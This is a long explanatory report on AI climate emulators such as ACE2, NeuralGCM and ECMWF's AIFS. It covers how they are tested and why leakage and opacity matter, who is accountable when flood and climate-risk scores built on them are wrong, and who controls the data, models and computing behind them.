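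Knüsel and Baumberger (2020), in *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models*, argue that learned models can help scientists understand the climate if scientists can argue from what they already know that the model represents the phenomenon accurately, and can simplify it enough to grasp how it works. ICON's learned equation for cloud cover is a good candidate because scientists can read it and compare it with known physics. ACE2, which has about 450 million parameters, is a much poorer candidate.

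How much a model's opacity matters depends on how the model is used. People can reasonably rely on a forecasting system they don't understand if it has been right hundreds of times. A projection for 2080 has no such record, so confidence in it has to come from reasons to think the model will respond correctly, and opacity makes those reasons harder to find.

Understanding how a model works also helps developers find the cause of an error. In a physics-based model, they can replace one component and see whether the error disappears. Most emulators have no separate component for rain or radiation. Developers could, for instance, retrain the network on simulations without moisture, but they would then be testing a different network.

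### What evaluators recommend

Beucler and colleagues set two minimum requirements for AI climate models. Researchers must be able to vary each forcing independently, and they must test the models outside their training conditions, including on extremes and on climates that never occurred. ACE2 nominally meets the first requirement, but only tests outside its training conditions can show whether its carbon dioxide input works.

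Ullrich and colleagues recommend using the climate community's existing tests, adding simplified ones, comparing AI models with other kinds of model, agreeing on a shared framework, and appointing a trusted independent organisation to run regular comparisons. They expect some developers to tune their models to the scores, so they would have every group publish all the scores, because improving all of them at once would be very difficult and would probably require a more physically realistic model. This may be too optimistic for scores based on the historical record, since ACE2 reproduced the observed warming over land through the wrong input.

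Pallotta and colleagues have carried out part of the plan by applying a standard set of climate-model tests to ACE2 and three versions of NeuralGCM. The models did well on large-scale temperature and wind patterns but had persistent problems with rainfall and tropical variability. Neither ACE2 nor NeuralGCM provides sea-level pressure, which the tests use, so the team trained another neural network to estimate its monthly averages. A poor score for sea-level pressure could therefore come from that network.

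In *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, Luca Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) argue that emulators should address a real scientific task, perform it reliably and be easy to adopt. Of 60 papers that had cited ACE2 by June 2026, they found only two that used it in a practical application to produce new knowledge. They recommend that developers define the task with its future users and, where possible, check the final result. In a flood study, for example, developers would compare the flood damage calculated from the emulator with the damage calculated from the physics-based model.

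### What real-time forecasts can reveal

In ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, teams forecast temperature, precipitation and sea-level pressure three and four weeks ahead. For each place, the organisers divide the past climate into five equally likely ranges, and teams give a probability for each range. A standard way to score such forecasts is

RPS = Σₖ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

where Fₖ is the forecast probability of the lowest k ranges combined, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome fell in one of them and 0 if it did not. Skill is 1 − RPS/RPS₀, where RPS₀ is the score for giving every range 20%.

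A team might give probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% to five temperature ranges, from coldest to warmest. If the warmest range occurs, RPS is 0.765 and RPS₀ is 1.2, so the skill is 0.36. If the coldest occurs, RPS is 1.765 and the skill is −0.47. One forecast is weak evidence of a team's skill, but a weekly contest covering the globe soon produces many forecasts to score.

Forecasting weather several weeks ahead is a useful test because the measured starting state no longer determines the outcome, so the model has to produce realistic statistics by itself. An earlier benchmark, ChaosBench, found that after about ten days AI weather models often did worse than a forecast that just used the long-term average.

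The contest helped CliMA's developers find three faults:

- *Model top.* Errors in the winds of the stratosphere led them to change the top of the model and the layer that absorbs waves there.
- *Sea ice.* They had started forecasts with a uniform freezing condition instead of a map of the ice. This caused errors in polar temperature and pressure that lasted beyond the first week.
- *Gravity waves.* The model's treatment of these waves caused errors in surface pressure and in the winds high in the atmosphere.

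Beucler and colleagues report that many of the resulting changes also improved later versions of the climate model. The faults in the model top and gravity waves probably matter more for projections, because they affect the winds throughout a simulation. The sea-ice fault was in the starting state, which has little influence after a few decades. CliMA's separate physical components made it easier to find the causes. An emulator's developers might see the same errors without knowing what to change.

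A high ranking in the contest is weaker evidence about climate than these diagnoses. Many teams correct their forecasts statistically, which improves the score but can hide faults in the model. Carbon dioxide also barely changes in four weeks, so a model that left it out would score almost as well.

### Independent testing and leaked data

The model developers in AIMIP largely examined their own work. Members of all six groups that entered models helped write *AIMIP Phase 1*, which sets out the rules and assesses the first results. The paper does report serious failures, including those of ACE2.1, the model entered by the lead author's institute. But developers who choose the tests may miss faults they did not think to look for.

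The project made outside checks possible by publishing its data in the format climate scientists already use. A typical model's output is about 190 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Baxter and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and Nanjing University, used these data to find the sudden temperature jumps in the ArchesWeather models and the memorised winds in cBottle. But to show that ACE2 relied on carbon dioxide for its land warming, they had to run the model themselves with altered inputs, so an independent evaluator needs the working model as well as its output.

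Independence does not help if the test data have leaked into the training data. The simplest form of leakage is testing a model on years it was trained on. Pallotta and colleagues acknowledge that the version of ACE2 they tested was trained on data for 1940–2020, so their results do not show how it performs outside its training conditions.

Leakage also occurs when developers use the test years to choose between versions of a model. If they compare 20 equally good versions, and chance alone gives the measured errors a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the version with the lowest measured error will, on average, appear about 0.19 °C more accurate than it is. ACE2.1's developers avoided this by training on 1979–2008, choosing between versions on 2009–2014 and leaving 2015–2024 for the test. Now that those results are public, developers can't treat 2015–2024 as unseen when they build the next version.

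A model trained and tested on ERA5 can also score well by copying ERA5's mistakes. For example, ERA5 shows the lower tropical atmosphere drying until about 1993, but this may be an artefact of changes in the observations, and two other reanalyses disagree with ERA5's overall trend. Models should therefore also be tested against other reanalyses and direct measurements. The best protection against leakage is to freeze a model and publish its predictions before the events occur, as teams do in the Weather Quest.

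### The evidence needed for three uses

The three uses differ most in how many direct checks are possible. A seasonal outlook for one river basin can be checked against 30 past winters. If the model gave a 40% chance of a dry winter every time, the share of dry winters could differ from 40% by about 9 percentage points through chance alone. There are far fewer checks for rare floods in the present climate, and none for the climate of 2080.

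| | Seasonal outlook | Ensemble under present climate | Projection for 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a purpose | Deciding how much water to keep in a reservoir next winter | Estimating the flood that has a 1% chance of occurring this year | Sizing a storm drain that must last until 2080 |
| Direct checks | Past winters left out of the training, then real-time forecasts | Ordinary variability in years left out of the training | None in time |
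| Main evidence needed | Better probabilities than the long-term average and a corrected physics-based forecast | The right frequency of rare events in a very long physics-based simulation, after training without such events | Correct responses when each forcing changes alone, and accurate results in pseudo-reality tests with several physics-based models |
| Need to understand the model | Low if the forecast record is long | Moderate, because observations of rare events are few | High |
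| Evidence that adds little | Scores for winters in the training data | More simulated years from the same emulator | A good match with the training period, or agreement between emulators trained on the same data |
| Position in late 2026 | Promising research, but the Weather Quest covers only weeks three and four | Year-to-year spread over land is too narrow in the AIMIP ensemble | Leading emulators do not yet combine a full ocean with separate effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols |

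## Who answers for AI-based climate information?

People who size storm drains or approve loans rarely test climate models themselves. They rely on a public weather service or a company that sells risk scores to do it. Weather services check AI forecasts before using them and can compare them with the actual weather within days. No organisation has an equivalent duty to check projections for the 2050s or 2080s, and most of the legal responsibility falls on whoever acts on them.

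### From an emulator to a mortgage

Suppose a research institute publishes an emulator. A risk firm uses it to simulate thousands of years of weather in a warmer climate, adds local detail with a downscaling network, and runs a flood model. The firm then tells a bank that a certain house has a 1% chance of a damaging flood each year. The bank grants a 25-year mortgage, and an insurer uses the same figure to set its premium.

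If the true chance is 2%, the probability of at least one flood during the mortgage is 40% instead of 22%. With damage of $200,000 per flood, the expected loss is $4,000 a year instead of $2,000. The insurer can raise its premium or withdraw at renewal, but the bank has already lent the money, and the owner may be left with a house that is hard to insure or sell.

| Link | Who checks the projection | What it has to disclose | What it loses if the projection is wrong |
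|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator developer | Journal reviewers, and other scientists if the model is open | Little by law; journals may require code and data | Reputation |
| Risk firm | Mostly its own staff | Mainly what its contracts require | Customers, and damages up to any limit in the contract |
| Bank or insurer | Its own staff and its financial supervisor | Significant climate risks, where reporting rules apply | Money on bad loans or underpriced policies |
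| Homeowner | Usually nobody | Known flood history when selling, in some places | Uninsured damage and a lower house price |

A city that buys the same data for a drainage plan is in much the same position as the homeowner, except that its taxpayers share the loss.

The developer and the risk firm know the most about the projection's weaknesses but have the least to lose if it is wrong. A developer who releases software under an open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 supplies it "as is" and excludes most liability. The bank provides the strongest formal check. The Bank of England's model-risk principles, for example, make large banks responsible for validating the models they buy as well as those they build. But a bank can do little validation if the seller keeps its method secret.

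### How weather services use AI

ECMWF made its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) part of its regular service in February 2025, starting with a single forecast. In July it added an ensemble of 51 forecasts, which it runs alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS; ECMWF, 2025).

ECMWF upgraded both its physics-based system, IFS, and its AI system, AIFS, on 12 May 2026. ECMWF (2026) reports that the new AIFS predicts ocean waves substantially better than the new IFS several days ahead, and that its snow cover is closer to observations. The new IFS treats heavy showers better and now uses observations to correct the air, ocean and sea ice together. ECMWF then had to train AIFS further to adapt it to the new IFS. It also stopped running other developers' AI models in real time, so its AI forecasts now come from a system it can correct itself. ECMWF's *Newsletter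 No. 187* (2026) describes the aim as combining the strengths of the two approaches without replacing physics-based modelling.

In the United States, NOAA introduced three systems in December 2025: a single AI forecast, an AI ensemble, and a larger ensemble that combines AI and physics-based forecasts. In early tests, the combined ensemble consistently beat both of its parts, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. TechSpot reports that the single AI system produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart. A Weather Service spokesperson said the AI models are meant to supplement the older ones, not replace them. In June 2026, the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* announced two public websites that compare the AI forecasts with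 observations.

The UK Met Office has moved more slowly. Its AI model FastNet, which it is developing with the Alan Turing Institute, is not yet operational, according to Meteorological Technology International. In the Met Office's *AI enables collaboration at a deeper level*, its chief AI officer, Kirstine Dale, says that AI forecasts must be verified, transparent and shown to be fit for purpose before forecasters use them. The Met Office expects future forecasts to blend AI and physics-based models, with meteorologists interpreting the results. Through its climate programme, AI4Climate, it is still exploring how AI could improve climate models and local projections.

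All three organisations still run physics-based forecasts, which they can compare with the AI ones. But an organisation that takes responsibility for a forecast may not have to pay for its errors. In *Brown v. United States*, relatives of fishermen who died in a 1980 storm off Massachusetts sued the government over a forecast made without data from a broken buoy. They won at trial, but an appeals court overturned the award in 1986 because US law protects the government from claims over policy decisions, such as how to run a forecasting service. The same law might protect a decision to use an AI model.

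### What the World Meteorological Organization has decided

National weather services agree on common rules through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency. In June 2025, its Executive Council adopted an AI action plan, planned technical guidelines for AI prediction and created a Joint Advisory Group on AI. The council also upheld national weather services as the "single authoritative voice" on warnings and services for weather, climate and water (WMO, 2025).

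All member countries met that October and agreed to build AI into the global forecasting network as a complement to existing methods, according to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025). They also requested a new strategy for the network and approved technical regulations on early warnings. The regulations are meant to help countries write the authoritative role of their weather services into national law.

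The advisory group first met on 27 January 2026. *Update on WMO AI Activities and Capacity Development Actions* (Bouchet, 2026) lists its tasks, which include identifying the risks of AI in weather services' work and advising on training. Most of its members come from public weather services, and in February it still had no named representative from industry. The group asked WMO staff to explore ways of working with private companies, but its terms of reference give it no power to approve or reject those companies' products.

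Detailed standards are still being prepared. WMO is revising its standard method for scoring forecasts, and a workshop on AI models, *Verification of AI-models in Operational Centers*, is meant to contribute to this. The Executive Council met again in June 2026 and adopted 11 resolutions and 21 decisions, but the secretary-general's summary for governments, *Outcomes of the eightieth session of the WMO Executive Council (EC-80)* (Saulo, 2026), lists none specifically on AI. The next full Congress is in June 2027.

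WMO currently holds, in *Artificial intelligence*, that human experts remain responsible for judging AI output and that rigorous verification must come before operational use. This position applies most clearly to warnings. If a weather service uses AI to predict a flood on Thursday, its forecasters decide whether to issue the warning. WMO's rules do not require a weather service to check a bank's flood score for 2050, which is not a public warning.

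### Who checks climate simulations?

Some countries produce official climate projections. In England, developers who apply for planning permission in areas at risk of flooding have to allow for heavier rain and higher river flows. The Environment Agency derives these allowances largely from Met Office projections. The developer and the planning authority therefore work from the same figures, and a public body has to defend them. But most decisions about loans, insurance and investments have no such official figures.

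Internationally, CMIP comes closest to a system of quality control. CMIP's guidance for the seventh phase describes one procedure for every model:

1. The modelling group registers its institution and model and submits a short description of how the model works. A person reviews the description, and CMIP won't register a model without one.
2. The group runs the experiments, using CMIP's standard forcing data where the protocol calls for them. CMIP encourages every group to complete eight core experiments.
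3. Software checks that the files follow the required format before they enter the archive.
4. If anyone later finds an error, the group must document it, withdraw the faulty data and publish a corrected version.

These rules make a simulation traceable, but they do not show that its climate is realistic. The automatic checks would accept a well-formatted file in which the continents cooled as the ocean warmed. Scientists judge realism later by analysing the archive. The procedure does not exclude AI models, but the leading emulators cannot yet run the full set of experiments. SamudrACE, for example, was trained only on a pre-industrial climate, so it could credibly be used for little beyond the control run.

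In *AIMIP Phase 1 Specification*, Bretherton (2025) describes AIMIP as a first step towards AI models that can take full part in CMIP, and says the project may later register as an official CMIP7 activity. AIMIP expects developers to document how they trained and selected their models and to release the trained networks, which goes further than CMIP's short model description.

The IPCC assesses published research and does not run or license climate models, so an AI simulation can reach an IPCC report through a scientific paper, like any other simulation. The last assessment already made extensive use of emulators, though these were much simpler than AI models. A workshop report published by CMIP (2026) notes that scientists calibrated FaIR, a small set of equations for global temperature and the carbon cycle, with output from full climate models. They will do so again for the next assessment.

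The IPCC's background material for its workshops on assessment methods (IPCC, 2026) covers AI alongside other ways of reviewing a large scientific literature. A separate IPCC task group on data recommends archiving the final data behind every figure in the next assessment and recording where the data came from. If authors follow this advice, readers will be able to tell which figures depend on an AI simulation. Readers will still have to judge whether the simulation suits their purpose, because the IPCC does not approve models for particular uses.

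### Commercial climate-risk scores

Risk firms use these public archives to inform decisions about single buildings. Fiedler, Pitman and colleagues (2021), in *Business risk and the emergence of climate analytics*, warned that businesses were using climate models for purposes the models were not built for. Modellers designed them mainly to study large regions over decades, but companies want to know the risk to a single factory or loan. Fine detail can make such an estimate look more certain than it is. Fiedler and colleagues feared that companies would misjudge their risks, misstate them in financial reports, or spend money on the wrong protection. They called for specialists who understand both climate science and business.

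In *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024) compared flood estimates for Los Angeles from First Street, a provider whose data cover the whole United States, with estimates from their own model, which represents the city's drains and channels in more detail. The two sets agreed on only about one in four of the properties at risk, and their estimates of the people and property exposed in individual municipalities differed by a factor of 4 to 18.

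Both models calculate the flow of water physically and the comparison concerned present-day floods, so neither AI nor uncertainty about future warming caused the disagreement. Projections for 2050 also include errors from the climate model and the downscaling. In *Let's get physical*, Hain, Kölbel and Leippold (2022) compared six sets of physical climate-risk scores for companies and also found large differences, even between providers with similar methods.

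Disagreement alone does not show which provider is wrong, and competing estimates can be useful if customers see several of them. But a bank that buys only one score does not see the disagreement, and it could choose the provider whose scores make its loans look safest.

AI makes these problems harder to spot because it produces detailed, realistic maps at little cost. In the CORDEX tests, downscaling networks trained only on past data usually underestimated how much the hottest days would warm. A customer could not detect that error by looking at the map, and the seller might not know of it either. Schmidt and colleagues find that emulator developers often fail to explain assumptions and limits in terms familiar to applied researchers. A loan officer three steps further from the developers is even less likely to receive such explanations.

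In late 2025 the property website Zillow removed First Street's climate-risk scores from its listings after estate agents complained that the scores were inaccurate and hurt sales. First Street defended its methods. No independent body had the job of settling the dispute, so buyers lost easy access to scores that may have been useful, and owners of wrongly scored houses got no formal correction.

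### What the law requires

The EU AI Act does not regulate climate projections or flood scores as such. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to a list of high-risk uses. The list includes pricing life and health insurance for individuals, but not pricing property insurance. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

The Act can still affect a projection indirectly. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list, so a bank that fed a flood score into an AI system for that purpose would have to meet the Act's requirements for the credit system, including those on data quality. The list also includes AI used as a safety component in running a water supply. The Act does not require anyone in either case to show that the underlying climate model responds correctly to carbon dioxide.

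Since July 2026, firms that sell environmental, social and governance ratings in the EU have had to get authorisation and publish information about their methods. The rules cover ratings of organisations and financial products, so they may apply to a score for a company's exposure to climate risk, but probably not to a score for a single house.

Disclosure rules mostly apply to the user of a projection. The international standard IFRS S2, which a growing number of countries have adopted in some form, requires companies to report significant climate risks and to explain the scenarios and main assumptions behind their analysis. It does not require the risk firm that supplied the projection to publish test results. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 but stopped defending it in court a year later.

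Court cases have followed the same pattern. The Conservation Law Foundation, an American environmental group, has sued oil companies for allegedly failing to prepare coastal fuel terminals for stronger storms and higher seas. No judgment appears to have held a climate-risk firm liable for a wrong projection. The homeowner in the earlier example would have a difficult case, because the owner had no contract with the firm and a single flood cannot show that the stated 1% chance was wrong. The best evidence would show that the firm ignored a known fault or sold the score for a use it had never tested.

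Florida's review of hurricane models is the clearest precedent for checking a provider of climate information. In the 1990s the state set up a commission of experts to review the computer models that insurers use to estimate hurricane losses. An insurer can base its rates on a model only if the commission has found the model acceptable. Reviewers examine the method and can see trade secrets in confidence, so the model's developer does not have to publish them.

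### Public authority, binding standards or openness?

Supporters of a strong public role want weather services and other public bodies to be the authoritative source of climate information. The people who choose the models and explain the uncertainty would then have no product to sell. Applicants for the same kind of permit would all use the same figures, so they couldn't pick whichever suited them. Public bodies already have the observations and expertise to check AI output. In a WMO pilot project, forecasters in Malawi run a Norwegian AI model themselves and compare its output with their existing forecasts before deciding how much to use it.

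The main cost is public money, which some of these bodies are short of. WMO is postponing part of its planned work because of a cash shortage. Official projections also take years to update and cannot cover every building. If everyone uses one source, its errors affect all of them. A public monopoly on warnings makes sense because people need one clear instruction in an emergency, but planners have time to compare several estimates for 2050.

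Binding standards would apply to the firms that sell projections, as in Florida. The standards could keep untested products out of mortgage and insurance decisions and give regulators access to secret methods. But reviews take time and money, which large firms can afford more easily than new ones. Approval might also give customers too much confidence. Florida's reviewers can compare hurricane models with decades of insured losses, but nobody has loss records for the climate of 2050. Regulators can require a firm to pass pseudo-reality tests and report the results, but they cannot certify that its projections are right.

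Many researchers favour voluntary openness, in which developers publish their models, data and test results and state which uses they have not tested. This is quick and inexpensive, and it has worked in AIMIP, where outsiders found faults that the developers had missed. It also suits methods that change every few months. But a firm with a weak product has little reason to take part, and homeowners cannot examine a neural network. Stated limits also tend to be dropped as information passes from one organisation to the next. The institute in the earlier example might warn that nobody has tested its emulator on rare floods, while the bank receives only the figure of 1%.

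Openness is probably enough while emulators remain research tools. The case for binding rules becomes much stronger once a score helps decide a loan, a premium or a building permit, because the person who bears the loss often did not choose the provider and cannot check its work. A modest rule would require every such score to come with:

- the climate models, training data and version of the product behind it;
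- the places, periods and kinds of event for which the provider has tested it, with the results;
- a range that includes the disagreement between climate models;
- a way for owners to challenge errors in local data, such as a missing flood wall.

The provider should also have to tell its customers when it finds a serious error, much as CMIP requires modelling groups to withdraw faulty data. A modelling group can now correct its simulation without the correction reaching a bank that relied on it. The rule would add some cost to each score, but much less than a full review of the model would. Regulators could reserve full reviews for products that many banks or insurers use, since an error in one of those would affect thousands of loans at once.

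## Who controls the data, models and computing power

Checking or improving a climate projection takes a model, data and a computer, and rich countries own most of these. AI could change that, because an emulator can run on a single graphics processor. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office makes this argument in Tandon (2026), *Experts*, a set of interviews with ten specialists. He expects climate-risk information to become much cheaper and easier to produce if AI emulates or speeds up existing models. Tandon also lists the risk that AI will worsen existing inequalities in climate science. Both could happen, since a country may be able to run a model but have no say in how it works.

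### Many small groups or a few large centres

Schneider and colleagues made wider access part of their case in 2023. They called for a distributed programme in which groups around the world would run and improve shared models. These groups would include people in the places most vulnerable to climate change, who know the local risks. Of the 14 authors, Ousmane Ndiaye worked at Senegal's weather agency and the others worked in the United States, Europe and Japan. In Caltech's article, Schneider objects that the rival plan, for 1 km modelling centres with 200 to 300 scientists each, would leave out developing nations.

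Supporters of large centres can reply that hardly any country could pay for a kilometre-scale model alone, so most countries will get one only by pooling money. An international centre could also give its poorer members a vote on which regions and scenarios to simulate, which they don't have at a German laboratory or an American company. But that vote would depend on the membership rules, and the plan by Stevens and colleagues had no treaty in 2024.

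The distributed plan also depends on calibration, an expensive central step. The cloud-computing estimate by Lütjens and colleagues implies a cost of about $260 per simulated year for a model with 100 km cells. Cells of 50 km need eight times as much computing, so a 30-year run would cost about $62,000 and a thousand runs about $62 million. A newer model written for graphics processors should cost less, and calibration can use shorter runs. Even so, very few weather services could afford to recalibrate a model after changing its cloud formula, though many could afford a few runs of one already calibrated. Unless a central group recalibrates the model for them, most services could use it but not develop it.

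Smaller groups could still contribute by simulating small areas in detail. The plan proposed by Schneider and colleagues needs such simulations, and they note that these suit rented cloud computers. A team in Dakar, for example, could simulate storms over the Sahel without owning a supercomputer.

### Running, training and producing the data

The table gives rough costs for emulators, assuming that a graphics processor rents for $3 an hour. The downscaling time comes from Ai2, and the other quantities come from the studies of ACE, ACE2 and kilometre-scale ICON described earlier.

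| Task | Computing needed | Rough cost | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate 10,560 years with ACE2 | One processor for a week | $500 | Most universities and weather services |
| Add 3 km detail to decades of weather in one region | One processor for 45 minutes | $2 | Most universities and weather services |
| Train the first version of ACE once | Four processors for 2.5 days | $720 | Many universities |
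| Produce 174 years of training data with 100 km cells | A physics-based model, at $260 a year | $45,000 | National laboratories and well-funded research groups |
| Produce decades of training data with cells near 1 km | Months on one of the largest supercomputers | Beyond most national research budgets | A handful of centres |

Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues argue in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) that only organisations with the largest computers and specialised engineers can develop the leading AI models. For an emulator like ACE, the computers are less of a barrier than this suggests. The larger cost is several years of salaries for people who train dozens of versions before finding one that works.

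The size of the data is also a practical obstacle. Eighty years of six-hourly maps for ACE2 take up about 1.7 terabytes before compression, and downloading them takes around eight days over an uninterrupted connection at 20 megabits per second. Mozaffari and colleagues also cite a count of only 32 countries with data centres built for AI. Researchers elsewhere can rent processors abroad, but they have to pay in foreign currency and accept the provider's terms.

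In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, based partly on models built by others, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS. Researchers could check those forecasts within weeks, but no one can check a projection for 2080 against the outcome for decades. A government making its own projection that far ahead would therefore need people who can examine the model itself.

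### Where observations are sparse

Free software does not make up for missing weather stations. ERA5 depends more on ECMWF's physics-based model where instruments are few. Mozaffari and colleagues cite studies in which ERA5's rainfall agreed less well with observations in tropical regions, including Central Africa, South America and Southeast Asia. In the southern and central Amazon, reanalyses show strong drying that rain gauges do not. An emulator trained and tested on ERA5 could reproduce that false trend without the test revealing it.

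Air temperatures in ERA5 are also wrong in the Ethiopian highlands. Christensen and colleagues found the error using GraphCast, Google's AI weather model. AI can therefore sometimes reveal faults in the data, but confirming them still requires local measurements.

Mozaffari and colleagues add that training favours rich regions because well-observed places dominate the loss function. This is doubtful for models trained on ERA5. Its grid has no gaps, so the loss normally gives equal areas equal weight, however many weather stations they contain. A network can match ERA5 as closely over Chad as over France, but the match is weaker evidence of accuracy in Chad because ERA5 itself is less certain there.

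They also propose giving more weight to errors in densely populated or vulnerable places. That makes sense for a heat warning, but it could make a climate emulator less accurate in those same places, because a model with large errors over the tropical Pacific, where few people live, will also get the rain wrong in Peru and Indonesia.

Weather forecasts are already much more accurate in rich countries than in poor ones. According to a study that Mozaffari and colleagues cite, a seven-day temperature forecast in a rich country is more accurate than a one-day forecast in a poor one. Another found that AIFS improved on ECMWF's physics-based forecast overall, with the largest gains in wealthier and more densely populated regions. Both results concern weather forecasts, but the same lack of observations in poorer countries also makes climate projections harder to check. Mozaffari and colleagues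 work mostly in Spain and Britain, and their review of published studies cannot show what African or island weather services would prioritise.

### How open the models are

According to *AIMIP Phase 1*, all eight entries have public code for training and running the model, but the licences differ:

| Model | Developer | Licence for the code | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2.1 | Ai2 | Apache 2.0 | ACE models are free to download |
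| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | MIT | Release expected under AIMIP's rules |
| NeuralGCM | Google | Apache 2.0 | CC BY-SA 4.0 for the versions available in 2024 |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | NVIDIA evaluation licence | Same licence |

Under the Apache and MIT licences, anyone may use, change and sell the software, and may keep their changes secret. CC BY-SA also permits commercial use, but people who share an adapted version must do so on the same terms. Google at first banned commercial use of NeuralGCM's trained networks, but dropped the ban in December 2024 (Hoyer, 2024, *NeuralGCM update*). The ban would have applied both to a small company selling forecasts to Kenyan farmers and to a global insurer. An evaluation licence is the most restrictive of the four, since it generally lets outsiders test a model but not build a service on it.

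Because ERA5 is also free, outsiders can retrain a model such as ACE2.1 from the beginning, for example to test the effect of leaving out a decade of data. Kilometre-scale simulations are harder to share, even when they are public, because they are so large that researchers usually have to work on the computer where the data are stored. The centre that owns the computer decides who gets an account.

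### What companies and public laboratories contribute

Companies have supplied much of the money and skill. Ai2 built the first version of ACE on a network design that NVIDIA had released as open-source software, according to Ai2 (2024). NVIDIA also gave computing time to the developers of DLESyM. NVIDIA sells the processors that these models run on, so it gains when more scientists use the models, whoever developed them. Google developed NeuralGCM and is paying for its extension, NeuralGCM+.

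That project shows both the benefit and the risk of depending on a company. Google has been developing NeuralGCM for forecasts of weeks to months, while Ai2 will work on projections for years to decades, which have a smaller market. Google.org's grant provides several million dollars over three years, but a climate model needs maintenance for decades. Ai2, a nonprofit, depends on the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, so its priorities could change as well.

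Ai2 plans to publish NeuralGCM+ with instructions for retraining and adapting it, which would let others continue the work if funding ended. It also plans to make the model faster on common graphics processors. Google reports that the atmosphere-only version simulates one year in eight minutes on a TPU, a chip that Google designs.

The companies' models in turn rely on public work. The European Union funds ERA5, which uses observations that governments around the world collect and share. *The Ai2 Climate Emulator* (Watt-Meyer, 2025) lists GFDL and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, both funded by the US government, among Ai2's partners. cBottle learned its fine detail from ICON, which German public institutions lead. DKRZ, a German climate computing centre, hosts the AIMIP results.

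A company can build a good emulator for a small fraction of what the public has spent on the data used to train it. This is a normal use of open data, and charging for ERA5 would hurt poor countries more than it would hurt Google. But governments still pay for observations and reference models while companies attract much of the attention, which may make those budgets harder to defend.

### Cuts to public research in the United States

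Public funding is not secure either. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would dismantle the National Science Foundation-funded National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado. NCAR leads development of the climate model CESM2, whose output GenFocal downscales, and of the Community Land Model.

A federal judge temporarily stopped the dismantling of NCAR in early June 2026, but Waldman (2026) warned in *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center* that the damage might already be done. In August the Environmental Defense Fund sued, arguing that the administration has no authority to close the centre, as Clark (2026) reports in *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*. This was the second federal lawsuit against the closure, according to Heltzell (2026) in *Environmental group sues over plan to shutter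 NCAR*. In a separate case, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Environmental Defense Fund are suing NSF and the White House for records of the plan.

The administration's 2026 budget proposal would also have abolished NOAA's research office, which includes GFDL, but Congress continued to fund it. Congress has similarly protected NSF. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) finds that the agency's standing collapsed within the executive branch while the committees that set its budget kept defending it.

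Closing these laboratories would leave existing emulators working but make new ones harder to build. GFDL, for example, helped design the random carbon dioxide runs used to train ACE2S-SHiELD+. Keeping a copy of the old output cannot replace its staff's knowledge of which new simulations to run.

### Options for wider control

Mozaffari and colleagues propose a "Climate Digital Public Infrastructure", a shared open-source system of data and models run as a public utility. Governments would pay for it because one user's access to a simulation doesn't reduce anyone else's, and companies have little reason to produce one for countries that can't pay. The main objection is that a government can withdraw, as the NCAR case shows. Several countries should therefore hold full copies of the important data and have staff who can run the models. That costs more than relying on one laboratory, but storing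 the data costs little compared with repeating decades of simulation.

Governments could also attach open-licence conditions to research grants and to time on public supercomputers. A developer who accepts either would have to publish the code, the trained network and enough of the training data to repeat the work. This costs little and lets outsiders find faults. Some companies would refuse and use their own computers, so the public would lose access to some of their expertise. The conditions should not apply to everyone who downloads ERA5, because checking who complies would turn an open dataset into a restricted one. They also would not help a weather service that has no staff to run the model.

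Through regional computing centres, several countries could share engineers, keep local copies of large datasets and adapt emulators with measurements missing from ERA5. The usual objection is the cost of electricity, cooling and new hardware every few years, and renting is cheaper for occasional use. But a centre for emulators can be small. Thirty-two current graphics processors draw about 40 kW, compared with 50 MW for each of the large centres that Stevens and colleagues propose. Permanent jobs would matter more than the machines, since trained engineers may otherwise leave for companies or laboratories abroad.

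None of these options produces new observations. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that customers pay for forecasts and risk scores, but hardly anyone wants to pay for the measurements behind them. The United Nations' Systematic Observations Financing Facility gives grants for weather stations in the poorest countries and on small islands, but stations need repairs and staff for decades after installation. Funding for stations also competes with more urgent needs, and an accurate storm forecast does little for a family without a safe building to go to. The argument for paying now is that missed measurements can't be made later, whereas a country can still buy faster processors in ten years.
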